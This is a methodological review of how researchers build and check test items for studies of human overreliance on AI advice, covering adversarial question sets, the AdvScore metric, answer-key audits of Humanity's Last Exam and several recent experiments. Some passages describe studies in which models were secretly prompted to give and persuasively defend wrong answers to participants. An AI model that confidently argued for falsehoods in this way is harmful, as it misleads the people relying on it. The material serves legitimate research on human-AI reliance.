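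They observed that in an earlier reading-comprehension project, people's own performance fell as the target model got stronger, which suggests that writers who struggle to fool a model may end up writing questions that people get wrong too. They also found that in a task on the sentiment of reviews, workers who edited sentences from real reviews produced more varied sentences than those who wrote from scratch. Someone building items for a study of office work could similarly start from real emails or invoices and change as little as possible.

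### Question sets that target language models

The researchers behind Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote all 817 of their questions themselves.

TruthfulQA targets popular misconceptions that GPT-3 was likely to have learned from the web, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. To build it, researchers sampled several GPT-3 answers to each draft question and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that GPT-3 models did significantly better on the untested questions. It also notes that the version of GPT-3 used as the filter is no longer available, so nobody can extend the filtered part in the same way.

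Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). A paid trainer wrote each question, linked to a web page that supported the answer, and looked at replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If all four were right, the trainer had to write a different question. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two websites.

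Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, applied a similar test to specialist questions. Experts submitted questions from their own fields, and a question went to human reviewers only if several leading models had answered it incorrectly.

### Scoring the gap between people and models

All these projects recorded whether a model failed, but most gave less attention to how well people did. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a score called AdvScore that takes both into account. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The probability that someone with skill *β* answers a question of difficulty *θ* correctly is

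*p* = *σ*(*γ*(*β* − *θ*)),

where *σ* is a function that converts any number into a probability and *γ* describes how strongly success on the question depends on skill. When skill equals difficulty, *p* is one half.

For each question, Sung and colleagues calculate this probability for a typical above-average person and a typical above-average model. Subtracting the model's probability from the person's gives the margin, *μ*. The full score is

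AdvScore = *μ*(1 + *κ*) / (1 + *δ*).

Here *δ* measures how much the chance of success varies among the most skilled people, which may mean the question is ambiguous. *κ* measures, from 0 to 1, how well the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. A positive score means the question favours people.

They also used the score to reward writers. A competition produced 399 questions, which an expert edited and filtered. Eight teams of trivia experts then played against models in tournaments and flagged badly posed questions, leaving 182 in the final set, AdvQA. The best players and the writers with the highest scores shared $1,100 in gift cards. One question asked for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. The human answer was Putin, while GPT-4 answered "Russia".

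AdvQA scored 0.31 and the *Trick Me If You Can* questions scored 0.13. Two other sets designed to be adversarial scored −0.07 and −0.21, because the models now did better on them than people did.

AdvScore would be a useful first screen for overreliance items, but researchers would still need separate accuracy requirements for people and models. Suppose people have a 35% chance of answering one question correctly and the model has a 5% chance, while on another question the chances are 95% and 65%. The margin is 0.30 in both cases, yet most people would get the first question wrong and the model would usually get the second one right. Researchers need questions that people usually get right and the model usually gets wrong. Sung and colleagues also acknowledge that the score doesn't account for the model's confidence.

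More recently, *AI, Take the Wheel*, the 2026 study of question-answering teams, used adversarial writing to create questions for measuring reliance. Some favour people and test whether a team is sceptical enough, while others favour the AI and give the team a chance to benefit from good advice.

### Why the existing sets need more work

Researchers can't use most adversarial sets unchanged in an overreliance study, because the builders chose questions that models get wrong and had no reason to require that the questions look routine or that ordinary people answer them correctly.

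| Set | How the task looks | Evidence that people can do it | Evidence that the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trick Me If You Can* | Quiz question | Experienced players got 89.7% of a sample right | Writers could submit questions without beating the model |
| Adversarial NLI | Statement to check against a passage | At least two people confirmed the answer | One wrong answer |
| TruthfulQA | Short question, often about a myth | One person with internet access got 94% of a sample right | At least one wrong answer for 437 questions, no test for 380 |
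| SimpleQA | Obscure fact | A second trainer found the same answer | At least one wrong answer from four models |
| AdvQA | Quiz question | Expert teams played the questions in tournaments | Answers from ten models |

Researchers who reuse these questions have to run the current target model on them first, since newer models answer many of them correctly. Among the items that the model still gets wrong repeatedly and confidently, those from Adversarial NLI would need only human screening, in which researchers measure unaided accuracy and ask whether the items seem ordinary. Checking a statement against a short passage resembles a normal part of many jobs, and the passage contains everything a participant needs. The two sets of quiz questions would also need only human screening if the participants were quiz enthusiasts, but for anyone else they would mostly test knowledge.

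SimpleQA is less suitable. One of its questions is about the exact day a Carrie Underwood album was certified gold. Almost nobody knows this, so the question would measure whether participants bother to search. TruthfulQA has a different problem. Lin and colleagues chose questions that some people answer falsely, so a participant who accepts the model's claim about coughing and heart attacks may have believed it already. Almost nobody outside the relevant specialism can answer the questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

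### Objections to selecting on failure

Critics argue that adversarial items capture the quirks of one model. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, the target model, BERT, scored zero on the final test items because only items it got wrong were kept. A different model, RoBERTa, trained on the same data, got 47.6% of them right, when guessing would give 33%. Wallace and colleagues found that questions written to defeat a search-based system also defeated neural networks, but questions written to defeat a neural network barely affected the search-based system.

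Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the problem in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using a filtering algorithm called AFLite. It trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the data, removes the examples that most of them get right, and repeats the process. Phang and colleagues filtered four datasets with each of 18 models. Filtering with stronger models made the remaining examples harder for nearly every model, so difficulty transferred to some extent. On one inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But scores fell most for models related to the filtering model, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filtering model.

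Nie and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by choosing at random among several versions of the target model on each try. Kiela and colleagues recommend combining models with different designs, but concede that this guarantees nothing about future models. The objection matters less for measuring overreliance than for ranking models. If researchers save the target model's wrong answers and show them to participants, it doesn't matter whether another model would have answered correctly. Transfer to other models matters when participants use a live assistant or when researchers want to reuse the questions with a different one.

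Another objection is that choosing questions because a model fails them distorts the sample. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that this can remove from the test whole skills that the target model has mastered. A new model can then rank first by making different mistakes from the target, because few of the remaining questions would expose those mistakes. They would still accept occasional contests, alongside conventional tests, that compare how hard it is to find failures in several systems.

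A randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) shows how the distortion arises. Workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, either with a model to fool or without one. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and those with a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong. If checkers rejected at least 20% of the questions they sampled from a worker, the researchers discarded all of that worker's questions. Of 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT, 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who", compared with 148 and 220 of the 1,130 questions from workers without a model. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that workers learned to avoid asking about dates and people because BERT handled those questions well.

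The main result is that models trained on the adversarial questions generally did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a varied collection of ordinary ones. This result is about training, and it doesn't show whether a question that one model gets wrong will also stump another.

An overreliance study can tolerate some distortion because it is meant to measure how people respond when the AI is wrong, not how often the AI is wrong. But the mix of errors still matters, because people may notice some kinds more often than others. If they notice wrong dates more often than wrong reasons, a set with few questions about dates will exaggerate how often they accept errors in general. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers ordinary questions to edit, which would keep the set closer to the original mix.

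Phang and colleagues also found that filtering favours examples on which human annotators disagree. This is a serious problem for overreliance items, which need a clear right answer, so the loop includes people who work out the answer independently.

### One item in three drafts

Suppose a researcher needs an item in which customer-service staff decide whether an online shop should accept a returned coat. The item and the model's answers here are invented.

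In the first draft, a delivery note records that the coat arrived on 6 May, and the returns policy allows 28 days from delivery. The customer sent the coat back on 5 June. The model replies that the shop should refuse the return because the period ended on 3 June. The answer is correct, so the writer revises the item.

The second draft adds to the order a belt that arrived separately on 12 May. The policy now allows 28 days "from delivery of the order". The model counts from 6 May and again recommends refusing the return. The writer meant the period to start when the whole order had arrived, which would extend it to 9 June, but two of the three people checking the question agree with the model because the coat arrived on 6 May. The researcher rejects the draft because the wording supports either reading.

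In the third draft, the writer adds a paragraph further down the policy saying that when an order is split, the 28 days begin when the last parcel arrives. The model still answers that the period ended on 3 June and the shop should refuse the return, and it repeats this without hedging in five new conversations. All three checkers find the rule and the belt's delivery date, and conclude that the shop should accept the coat. The researcher keeps the item and saves the model's reply with it.

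## Choosing where the wrong advice comes from

The researcher with the returned-coat item now has a question that the target model gets wrong and a saved copy of the model's reply. Participants could get the wrong advice by asking the target model themselves, asking a weaker model that fails more reliably, reading the saved reply, or reading a reply that the researcher wrote. These sources differ in how closely they resemble ordinary use, how much the researcher controls, and what the researcher has to hide from participants.

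| Source of wrong advice | Realism | Control | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live current model | People use a real assistant and can ask follow-up questions | Replies vary, and some will be right | Low, since the tool is what it appears to be |
| Live weaker model | The errors are genuine, but users of better models may never see them | Fewer right answers, but replies still vary | Researchers give people a tool they picked for its unreliability |
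| Recorded wrong answers | A model produced the words, but nobody can question it further | Researchers can check every word in advance | Participants may think a model is answering them |
| Errors written by researchers | Depends on how well the researchers imitate a model | Researchers choose the exact mistake | Researchers present their own words as an AI's |

A live current model gives the most direct evidence about a tool that people use now, but it won't always give a wrong answer where the study requires one. If a model gets each of six items wrong 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 53% of participants (0.9⁶) will see six wrong answers. The rest may also differ in how readily they accept wrong answers, because someone who words a question carefully or asks the model to check its reply is more likely to get the right answer and probably less likely to accept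 a wrong one.

Recorded answers remove this variation, and other researchers can reuse them after a company withdraws the model. But participants can't ask follow-up questions, which are one way people test an answer they doubt.

Researchers who write the errors themselves can choose the exact mistake. Two replies about the coat could be identical except for the date and the verdict, so any difference in how people respond would come from that change. In studies of doctors and programmers, researchers have also planted errors in diagnoses and code. Researchers who do this owe participants an explanation afterwards, especially if someone might act on the false information.

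In some studies, researchers combine these approaches by choosing a wrong answer and secretly instructing a capable model to give or defend it in its own words.

### Film questions, live and recorded

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) started with a live weak model and then switched to recordings. Their five experiments had 3,132 participants in total. Each got the same six questions about films and could always decline to answer.

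The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People rarely write about such details, so a model is likely to make up an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues wanted the advice to be nearly always wrong because following an AI's advice is usually sensible. People who stop saying "I don't know" on these questions can't be benefiting from a reliable tool.

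The wrong advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a StepFun model that was easy to embed in the survey software. It almost always got these questions wrong, although several newer models answered most of them correctly. Participants never saw the model's name.

#### Results study by study

Study 1a had 314 participants, and those with AI access could send each question to the live model. Participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those with access. The researchers counted blank replies and random typing as declining, but counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer.

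The live model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the researchers used recorded answers in Study 1b, which had 310 new participants. They took three answers the model had given to each question in Study 1a and showed one at random to anyone who asked for advice. The share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it. The effect persisted with recorded answers, which suggests that it did not depend on a live model.

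Studies 2, 3 and 4 used the same recordings but paid some participants for accuracy. These participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The others had no money at stake on their answers.

| Study | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI and with AI | Correct, without AI and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% and 1% | 28% and 10% |
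| 2 | Yes | 21% and 2% | 33% and 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% and 2% | 28% and 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% and 8% | 27% and 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% and 1% | 27% and 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% and 7% | 27% and 14% |

Study 2 was the only one that measured confidence. Without payment, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it, although the people with AI got far fewer answers right. People in this study answered "I don't know" less often even without AI, perhaps because rating their confidence encouraged them to guess. The drop from 44% to 3% and the rise in confidence therefore come from different participants answering under different conditions.

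Study 3 dropped the confidence ratings and reminded participants of the payment rule before every question. Study 4 displayed the advice automatically, as a search engine might. "I don't know" answers almost disappeared there too, so the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask for advice.

#### What payment changed

Payment made people less likely to ask for advice. The average number of questions on which they asked for it fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in Study 2, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. With AI available, payment raised the share of correct answers by five to seven percentage points in all three studies. Without AI, it raised accuracy only in Study 2.

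Payment had a weaker effect on how often participants answered "I don't know". It made no significant difference in Study 2 but raised the rate both with and without AI in Study 3. In Study 4, the increase was significant only with AI. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI access would weaken payment's effect on this answer, but none of the studies supported the prediction.

The payment rule also gives an estimate of how much the advice cost participants. Declining a question cost nothing, and answering gained them money on average only if their chance of being right was above 50%. Based on the Study 2 percentages, the average paid participant would have lost about 7 cents over the six questions without AI and about 38 cents with AI.

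#### Two recordings that were not wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues describe the recorded answers as incorrect, but two of the eighteen at least partly match their answer key. One recording says the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green, which the key accepts. Another describes the *Bend It Like Beckham* uniform as white with dark blue trim, and the key accepts "white".

On each of those two questions, a participant who asked for advice had a one-in-three chance of seeing the acceptable answer. Someone who copied the main point of every recording would therefore average (1/3 + 1/3) / 6, or about 11% correct. Unpaid participants with AI scored between 7% and 11%, so many of their correct answers may have been copied from the advice. Paid participants scored 14% to 17%, which is better evidence that some people overrode the advice.

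#### Few participants knew the answers

Without AI, participants got only about 28% of the questions right. In the unpaid part of Study 2, they declined to answer 17% and got the remaining 55% wrong. Wrong advice could therefore lower the group's accuracy by at most 28 points, since participants would have missed or declined most questions anyway. It lowered accuracy by 18 points, so some people probably gave up correct answers they already had or could have reached.

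The film questions therefore mainly test whether people will withhold judgement when an AI offers them an answer. This is worth measuring because admitting ignorance is often the right response to a question one can't answer. But to show people abandoning correct answers, a question needs to be one that many more people answer correctly without the AI. Participants might have checked some details by looking up a still from the film, but the researchers didn't record whether anyone used other sources.

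### Instructing a capable model to be wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used hidden prompts to control the AI's accuracy. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. The problems were adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

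Participants could choose whether to consult the assistant, which The Algorithmic Bridge identifies as ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The hidden prompts made it give the correct answer on some trials and a confident wrong one on others. *From cognitive load to cognitive surrender* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that people consulted it on more than half of the trials. Their accuracy was about 25 percentage points above baseline when the AI was right and about 15 points below when it was wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues add that people who consulted the AI when it was wrong also became more confident, and that neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the pattern.

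The researchers randomised the accuracy of the advice instead of sorting items by whether a model happened to get them right. Items that a model gets wrong may also be harder for people, so randomising makes item difficulty a much less likely explanation for the gap. The choice of problems is a weakness, because a participant may recognise the style and look for a trick.

#### An assistant that is wrong every time

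Someone who uses the same assistant repeatedly might notice that it is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants first answered all the questions alone, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those five again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer.

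The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant.

The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% of those with the always-correct assistant adopted its answer, compared with 61% of those whose assistant had been wrong every time. The 128 students in Experiment 2 got no such feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%. But the fifth question was one on which the participant had reported little confidence, so many might have switched with little persuasion.

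Experiment 3 used a harder test. For the fifth question, the researchers chose the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. They also randomly assigned the 420 participants to get feedback or not, and to have a conversation or see a one-line hint that stated an answer without reasons.

| | Wrong answer adopted after four correct answers | Wrong answer adopted after four wrong answers |
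|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. So without feedback, the assistant being wrong every time didn't measurably protect people, and nearly half of those who talked to it gave up a correct answer. This is closer to overreliance in the strict sense than the film questions are, because everyone started with the right answer. Some may have been right by luck, though, since average accuracy on these questions was about 50%, which is what guessing would give.

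The result means that researchers can show participants many wrong answers without making them more sceptical, provided participants don't find out that the answers are wrong. That may not hold for items that people can easily check, because checking gives them feedback.

Jones and colleagues also found limits to how well researchers can control a live model. When the assigned answer was false, the models abandoned it in 8% of conversations overall and in 54% of those about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. When a model conceded after disagreeing with a participant, the participant adopted the assigned answer in only 8% of cases, compared with 71% otherwise. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before the last experiment, so the researchers switched to GPT-5, which never conceded in 702 conversations. A study with recorded answers would have avoided both problems.

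### Using planted advice to find people who overrely

In the experiments with films and reasoning problems, researchers compared groups. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) used items with planted errors, which they call probe questions, to classify individuals.

Participants played a doctor treating aliens during a 20-minute shift. Each alien had a list of symptoms and a set of rules for choosing a medicine, so the task was a logic puzzle that required no medical knowledge. An AI recommended a medicine for most patients, and the researchers designed its output themselves. During the first ten minutes, every fourth question was a probe with a deliberately wrong recommendation. The other recommendations were for the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

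In the first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues split 147 participants into a more overreliant half and a less overreliant half. Responses to two probes, which took about six minutes to reach, were enough to classify 92% of participants correctly. Easy probes worked better than hard ones, as the researchers had expected, because people of all kinds tend to rely on the AI when a question is hard. Adding response times or personality scores didn't improve the classification.

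The 92% figure probably overstates how well two probes predict later behaviour. The researchers divided participants by their behaviour across the first half of the session, which appears to include their responses to the probes. They also counted accepting a second-best medicine as overreliance, even though it earned half marks.

In the later part of the experiment, participants in the less overreliant half accepted 58% of second-best recommendations but only 22% of wrong ones. Swaroop and colleagues infer that these people checked that a recommended medicine worked and then stopped looking for a better one. A researcher who writes errors into the advice therefore has to decide whether it should fail a quick check or pass one even though a better option exists, because this choice can considerably change the measured rate of overreliance.

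A second experiment, with 526 participants, used the probes to decide what help each person got. People classified as overreliant no longer saw recommendations when the AI was uncertain, and they became more accurate than similar people who received other forms of help. There was no significant improvement across all participants. The benefit also depended on an idealised AI whose uncertainty always coincided with its wrong answers, which isn't guaranteed with real models.

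#### Ten impossible uses for a paperclip

Researchers can also plant errors in a list and count how many a person accepts. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) did this at the end of a five-day, 992-person study of personalised chatbots. They asked participants for alternative uses for a paperclip and offered 20 prepared suggestions in an AI assistant window. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router or marking a page in a book. The other ten were supposed to be impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal. They measured overreliance by counting the impossible suggestions each participant submitted.

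According to the instructions, participants would earn $0.10 for each plausible use, up to 20, and another $2 if all 20 were plausible, but everyone received the full $4. People who talked to a personalised chatbot over the five days did not accept significantly more impossible suggestions than people whose chatbot kept no information about them.

The task is quick, needs no specialist knowledge and includes good advice as well as bad. But under the payment rule, a participant who had given up on the $2 bonus lost nothing by submitting a doubtful suggestion, so copying one doesn't show that the person believed it. Some of the uses listed as impossible are also possible, such as replacing a compass needle, which a magnetised steel paperclip can do, and picking a deadbolt lock, which people sometimes manage with bent paperclips. A participant who submitted either use because they knew it could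 work would look overreliant. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether their automatic scorer could match responses to the list, but that doesn't show that the list is right.

### Do written errors resemble real ones?

Researchers who write the wrong advice may produce mistakes that models wouldn't make, and people may catch those mistakes more or less often than real ones. For example, in one of the film recordings, Monica, "played by Monica Bellucci", drives an Alfa Romeo. Paola Cortellesi plays the part, so anyone who remembers the actor has a reason to doubt the car as well. A researcher writing an error would probably have changed only the car, leaving readers without that clue.

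In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of participants to adopt the wrong answer on the last question, while one-line hints persuaded 17%. A researcher who writes only a bare wrong answer could therefore greatly underestimate how often people would accept the same error from a chatbot that explains itself.

Having a model write the advice doesn't fully solve the problem. In Jones and colleagues' study, models arguing for false answers used mathematics less often than models arguing for true ones, and they more often began by acknowledging the participant's view. A model that makes a mistake on its own might argue for it differently than one told to defend a false answer.

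The main reply is that written errors hold the advice constant. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a warning label reduces overreliance. If people who see the label and people who don't get different errors from a live model, those errors may partly explain the difference between the groups. Giving both groups the same written errors rules this out, and the comparison is useful even if the errors are slightly unnatural. This reply is weaker for a study estimating how often a product's users are misled, because that depends on the errors they actually encounter.

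Recorded answers also hold the advice constant, and they come from a model, so they are the better default when the target model fails the item. Written errors are for cases where the researcher needs a particular mistake or a closely matched pair of right and wrong replies. In the coat example, the researcher can also save the replies from the five repeat conversations, check that each one recommends refusing the return, and show each participant one reply at random.

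## Checking the items before the study

The coat question looked ready after its third draft, because the model had repeated its mistake in five new conversations and three checkers had agreed on the right answer. Researchers still need to run a pilot, a small trial before the main study, to answer four questions about each item:

1. Is the answer key right?
2. Does the target model fail reliably?
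3. Does its wrong answer sound confident?
4. Do people without AI find the item ordinary and solve it?

Checking starts with the answer key because an item with a wrong key can look ideal. The model may answer correctly every time without hedging, and researchers using the wrong key will record this as a reliable, confident failure.

### How wrong keys accumulate

When researchers keep only the items that a model fails, a larger share of the remaining items have a wrong answer in the key. Suppose 30 of 1,000 items (3%) are badly keyed and the model answers 90% of items correctly. It fails 97 of the 970 correctly keyed items and is also marked wrong on the 30 badly keyed ones, so researchers keep 127 items, of which 24% are badly keyed. This share grows as the model becomes more accurate. At 98% accuracy, the model fails only about 19 correctly keyed items, and 61% of the kept items are badly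 keyed.

This calculation assumes that the model never matches a wrong key. In practice it sometimes will, for instance if it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a formula that allows for this:

*θ* = *πc* / *f*.

*π* is the share of items in the original pool that have wrong keys, *c* is the share of those items that the researchers keep, *f* is the share of all items they keep, and *θ* is the share of kept items that have wrong keys. The example above sets *c* to 1. Guo measured *c* on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that people have relabelled twice, and found a median of 0.53 when the filter was a single image classifier. With that value, the shares in the example fall to 14% and 45%, still far above 3%.

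Guo also tested stricter filters. The label was wrong for 11.1% of all the photographs, 28% of those that one classifier got wrong, and 61% of those that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of that last group were correctly labelled and showed a single kind of object. These are the hard but fair cases that such a filter is supposed to find.

Errors in the answer key can considerably inflate measured overreliance. Suppose people accept wrong advice 30% of the time and right advice 90% of the time. If the key is wrong on 24% of the items counted as having wrong advice, and the advice on those items is actually right, measured overreliance would be 0.76 × 30% + 0.24 × 90%, or about 44%, instead of 30%.

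### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam was at risk of including wrong answers because its organisers kept specialist questions that leading models had failed. FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for science, audited the biology and chemistry questions in 2025 using human reviewers and AI analysis. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading based on published research.

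The exam's organisers replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They had recruited students from leading US universities to solve two samples of 200 questions, and estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. The rate was about 18% on a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, and rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

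The organisers argue that a lone reviewer can miss something that settles the answer, such as a decades-old paper. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. They acknowledge that they didn't expect their original reviewers to verify every solution in full.

This is a reasonable defence of an exam at the edge of human knowledge, but it doesn't make the disputed questions suitable for measuring overreliance. If experts need an obscure paper to settle a question, it is hard to fault an ordinary participant for accepting a wrong answer. Researchers writing items for an overreliance study can drop a question over one unresolved objection, because they can write another.

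In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 questions, passing 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions affected only the worked solution, so not every revised question had a wrong answer. Among the questions that did not pass unchanged, they judged 58.6% of the answers valid in biology and medicine and 67.3% in chemistry. Both figures would be higher if they included the questions that passed.

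One question with a faulty key was about a technique in which one language model checks text drafted by another. It asked what share of the draft the checking model would accept if the two models were identical. In theory it would accept the whole draft, but the key gave a lower figure because of small numerical differences in how the hardware does the calculations, so anyone using the key would have marked a correct answer wrong.

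When researchers select questions that a stronger model fails, they can end up with flawed questions, as happened with the physics questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of them, which found that 16 had wrong or physically impossible reference answers. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, a question on metal fatigue depended on a maximum number of load cycles, for which engineers use both one million and ten million.

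Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine the 98 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt. The physicists attributed 86 of these failures to the question or its answer key, four to the automatic grader and eight to the model. A researcher who had used all 98 as examples of AI error would have misclassified 90 of them. The 86 include ambiguous questions and missing assumptions, so that count isn't directly comparable with the 16 wrong answers in the other review.

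### Ways to check a key

The most direct check is to have people answer the item without seeing the answer key. For *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict a character's decisions, three experts did this for 176 questions. All three chose the keyed answer on 157, and two of the three chose it on the other 19. A fourth expert then approved those 19 unchanged, but did so by comparing the options with the key, so the approval is weaker evidence than the blind answers.

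Writing out a full solution can also expose mistakes. Contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of questions designed to be hard for models, had to do this, and several corrected their answers as a result. Questions that no model solved went back to their contributors for another review. Another paper called *Beyond accuracy*, on statistical reasoning, similarly reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two errors in the answer key of a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions.

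Human review after filtering seems to reduce labeling errors. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a classifier misidentified and that people then selected as clear pictures of single objects. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. When Guo applied a similar filter to ImageNet photographs without human review, 24% of the remaining labels were wrong. The 10% figure comes from one annotator and could plausibly be between 5% and 16%.

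Researchers who plant errors need to check that each one really is an error. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the most common source of wrong labels was the way people had constructed the benchmark. Inserting errors was one of the procedures that could result in an answer being labeled as better when it wasn't. The paperclip list had a similar weakness, because it included "impossible" uses that were possible.

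The scoring method also needs checking. On one physics problem, an automatic grader gave Ansari and colleagues' model no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity. Grading errors like this accounted for 40 of the 56 failures they examined in that set of problems.

### Does the model fail every time?

A model may get an item wrong once by chance. Suppose a pool contains 50 items that the model fails 90% of the time and 150 that it fails 20% of the time. If researchers test each item once and keep those the model fails, they can expect to keep 45 of the first kind and 30 of the second. When participants put these 75 items to the model, it will fail only 62% of the time on average.

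Requiring five failures in five attempts leaves about 30 items, nearly all from the reliable group. The model fails these about 90% of the time. But this rule discards about 20 good items that the model happened to answer correctly once. Allowing one correct answer in five keeps about 47 items, with an average failure rate of 88%, so it is probably the better rule when good items are scarce.

These results assume that there are only two kinds of item. For an item with an unknown failure rate, five failures in a row are weak evidence, because the rate could plausibly be as low as 55%. Twenty failures in a row would raise that lower limit to about 86%.

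Current models still vary a good deal between attempts at the same question. On the physics questions that Ansari and colleagues kept after their audit, GPT-5.6-Sol was right in 78.7% of attempts but solved 91.4% of the questions at least once in four tries. About 60% of its wrong answers were therefore on questions that it solved in at least one other attempt.

Humanity's Last Exam accepted a short-answer question only if every model used for screening got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. When the organisers later tested those models on the finished exam, GPT-4o got 2.7% right and o1 got 8.0%. The organisers attribute these correct answers to randomness in the models' output, though the looser rule for multiple-choice questions probably contributed.

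Repeated failure matters most when participants will use a live model. Researchers who show a saved reply need only one wrong answer, but they can run the item several more times to learn whether the mistake is typical of the model or rare.

### Three measures of confidence

Researchers can ask the model how confident it is, see whether it repeats the same answer, or ask readers how sure it sounds. These measures can give different results.

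Researchers using the standard prompt for Humanity's Last Exam ask models for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. They then calculate the calibration error, a measure of the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. It was 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-5, so both often gave wrong answers with high confidence. But faulty items exaggerate the gap. After Zhai and colleagues revised the question or answer of some items, GPT-5.2's calibration error on those items fell from 63% to 28%.

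A model's stated confidence does give some indication of whether its answer is wrong. In Shi and colleagues' data, an item that Claude Sonnet answered correctly had a 73% chance of receiving a higher confidence score than one it answered incorrectly. The figure for Gemini was 68%, and it would be 50% if confidence were unrelated to correctness.

To measure agreement, researchers ask the same question several times and calculate the share of replies that give the most common answer. If the model recommends refusing the coat in four conversations and accepting it in one, agreement is 0.8. Agreement differs from the failure rate, since a model that gives five different wrong answers fails every time but has an agreement of only 0.2.

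A model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Shi and colleagues used agreement across five of the model's answers to decide when to trust a person over the model. On tasks about deception, this method missed many cases where the person could have corrected the model, presumably because the model kept repeating its mistake.

Participants normally see neither of these numbers, so they have to judge how sure the model is from its wording. A model could give the same answer five times and tell the user to double-check it each time. Steyvers and colleagues found that wording and length affect how far people trust an answer, so researchers can ask a separate group of pilot readers to rate how sure the saved reply sounds on a scale from 1 to 5. The readers should not know the right answer, since knowing it could affect their ratings.

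Researchers should use the readers' rating to decide whether an item passes, because it is closest to what participants will experience. Stated confidence and agreement are easier to collect, so they are useful for making a shortlist. Researchers should request the confidence score in a separate conversation, because asking for it may change the wording of the model's reply.

### Testing the items on people

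Unaided accuracy should be measured on people who resemble the participants but won't take part in the main study. Three people per item are too few, because if only 60% of people can solve an item, there is still a 22% chance that all three will. Thirty people give a better but still rough estimate. If 24 of them succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%.

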